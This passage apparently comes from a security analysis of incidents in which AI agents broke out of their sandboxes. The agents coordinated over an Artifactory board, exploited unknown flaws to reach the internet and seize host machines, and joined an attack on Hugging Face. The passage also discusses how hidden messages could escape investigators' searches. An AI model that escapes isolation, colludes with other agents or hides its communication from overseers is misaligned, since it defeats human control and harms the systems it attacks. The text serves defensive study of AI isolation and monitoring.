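Some steps in these cases would have violated noninterference even if every component had worked as its makers intended, while others depended on flaws of the kind that a proof assumes away:

| Step | What it depended on | Would a proof attempt have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in Artifactory, from May | The shared credential, as OpenAI had set it up | Yes, if the model included Artifactory |
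| New board, July 8 | Ordinary permission to install packages | Yes, if the model included Artifactory |
| Administrator control of Artifactory, June 26 | An unknown flaw in Artifactory | Only if the proof covered Artifactory's code |
| Internet access, from July 8 | Unknown flaws in Artifactory | Only if the proof covered Artifactory's code |
| Control of the machine around a container, July 9 | A weakness in the sandbox | Only if the proof covered the sandbox's code |
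| Posts on the wiki | A website that accepted the agents' edits | Only if the model included the website |

A verified kernel such as seL4 might have prevented the escape from a container to its host machine. It would not have stopped the messages on the board, because they went through a service the agents had permission to use.

The flaws also show the risk of putting a large commercial program in the trusted computing base. Agents exploited at least three previously unknown flaws in Artifactory between June 26 and July 13. For most of that time, a valid proof that assumed Artifactory was correct would have had a conclusion that was false of the real system.

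Blocking the board would probably have reduced the damage without preventing every break-in. According to OpenAI, two agents independently took control of the machines running their containers on July 9, so at least some agents could break in without help. But the attack on Hugging Face used credentials and techniques that individual agents had posted for the others, and it is hard to see how 700 isolated agents could have joined it. Each flaw the agents exploited also gave them more places to communicate, because once they had reached the internet, they could share files through outside services.

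### Messages that anyone could read

The messages on both boards were mostly readable. On Artifactory, agents wrote their names, questions and offers of help in abbreviated English. They compressed and encoded files to send them in short pieces, but used standard formats, and investigators decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files identified. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid detection by people. These cases are therefore strong evidence that isolation can fail, but only weak evidence about steganography.

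The incidents are also weak evidence that steganography was absent, because both investigations looked for communication that a reader could recognise. OpenAI selected most of the Artifactory transcripts by searching for the main board's location and the prefix that agents put on their messages, so an agent that used only some other channel might not appear in the transcripts. The Nightingale researchers looked for websites where agents might be able to write, then read the contents. They would have missed a hidden message in an ordinary-looking edit.

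The part of the cache that held the main board also contained about 18.8 million entries without the usual prefix. Wijk and colleagues examined these with the help of an OpenAI researcher and concluded that they did not look like intentional communication. That is a reasonable reading, but well-hidden messages would look the same. One hidden bit per entry would total about 2.35 megabytes. Nothing suggests that the agents did this, and they had little reason to while the open board worked. Now that OpenAI reads its agents' reasoning and pages staff about unauthorised coordination, agents that still want to communicate have more reason to hide it.
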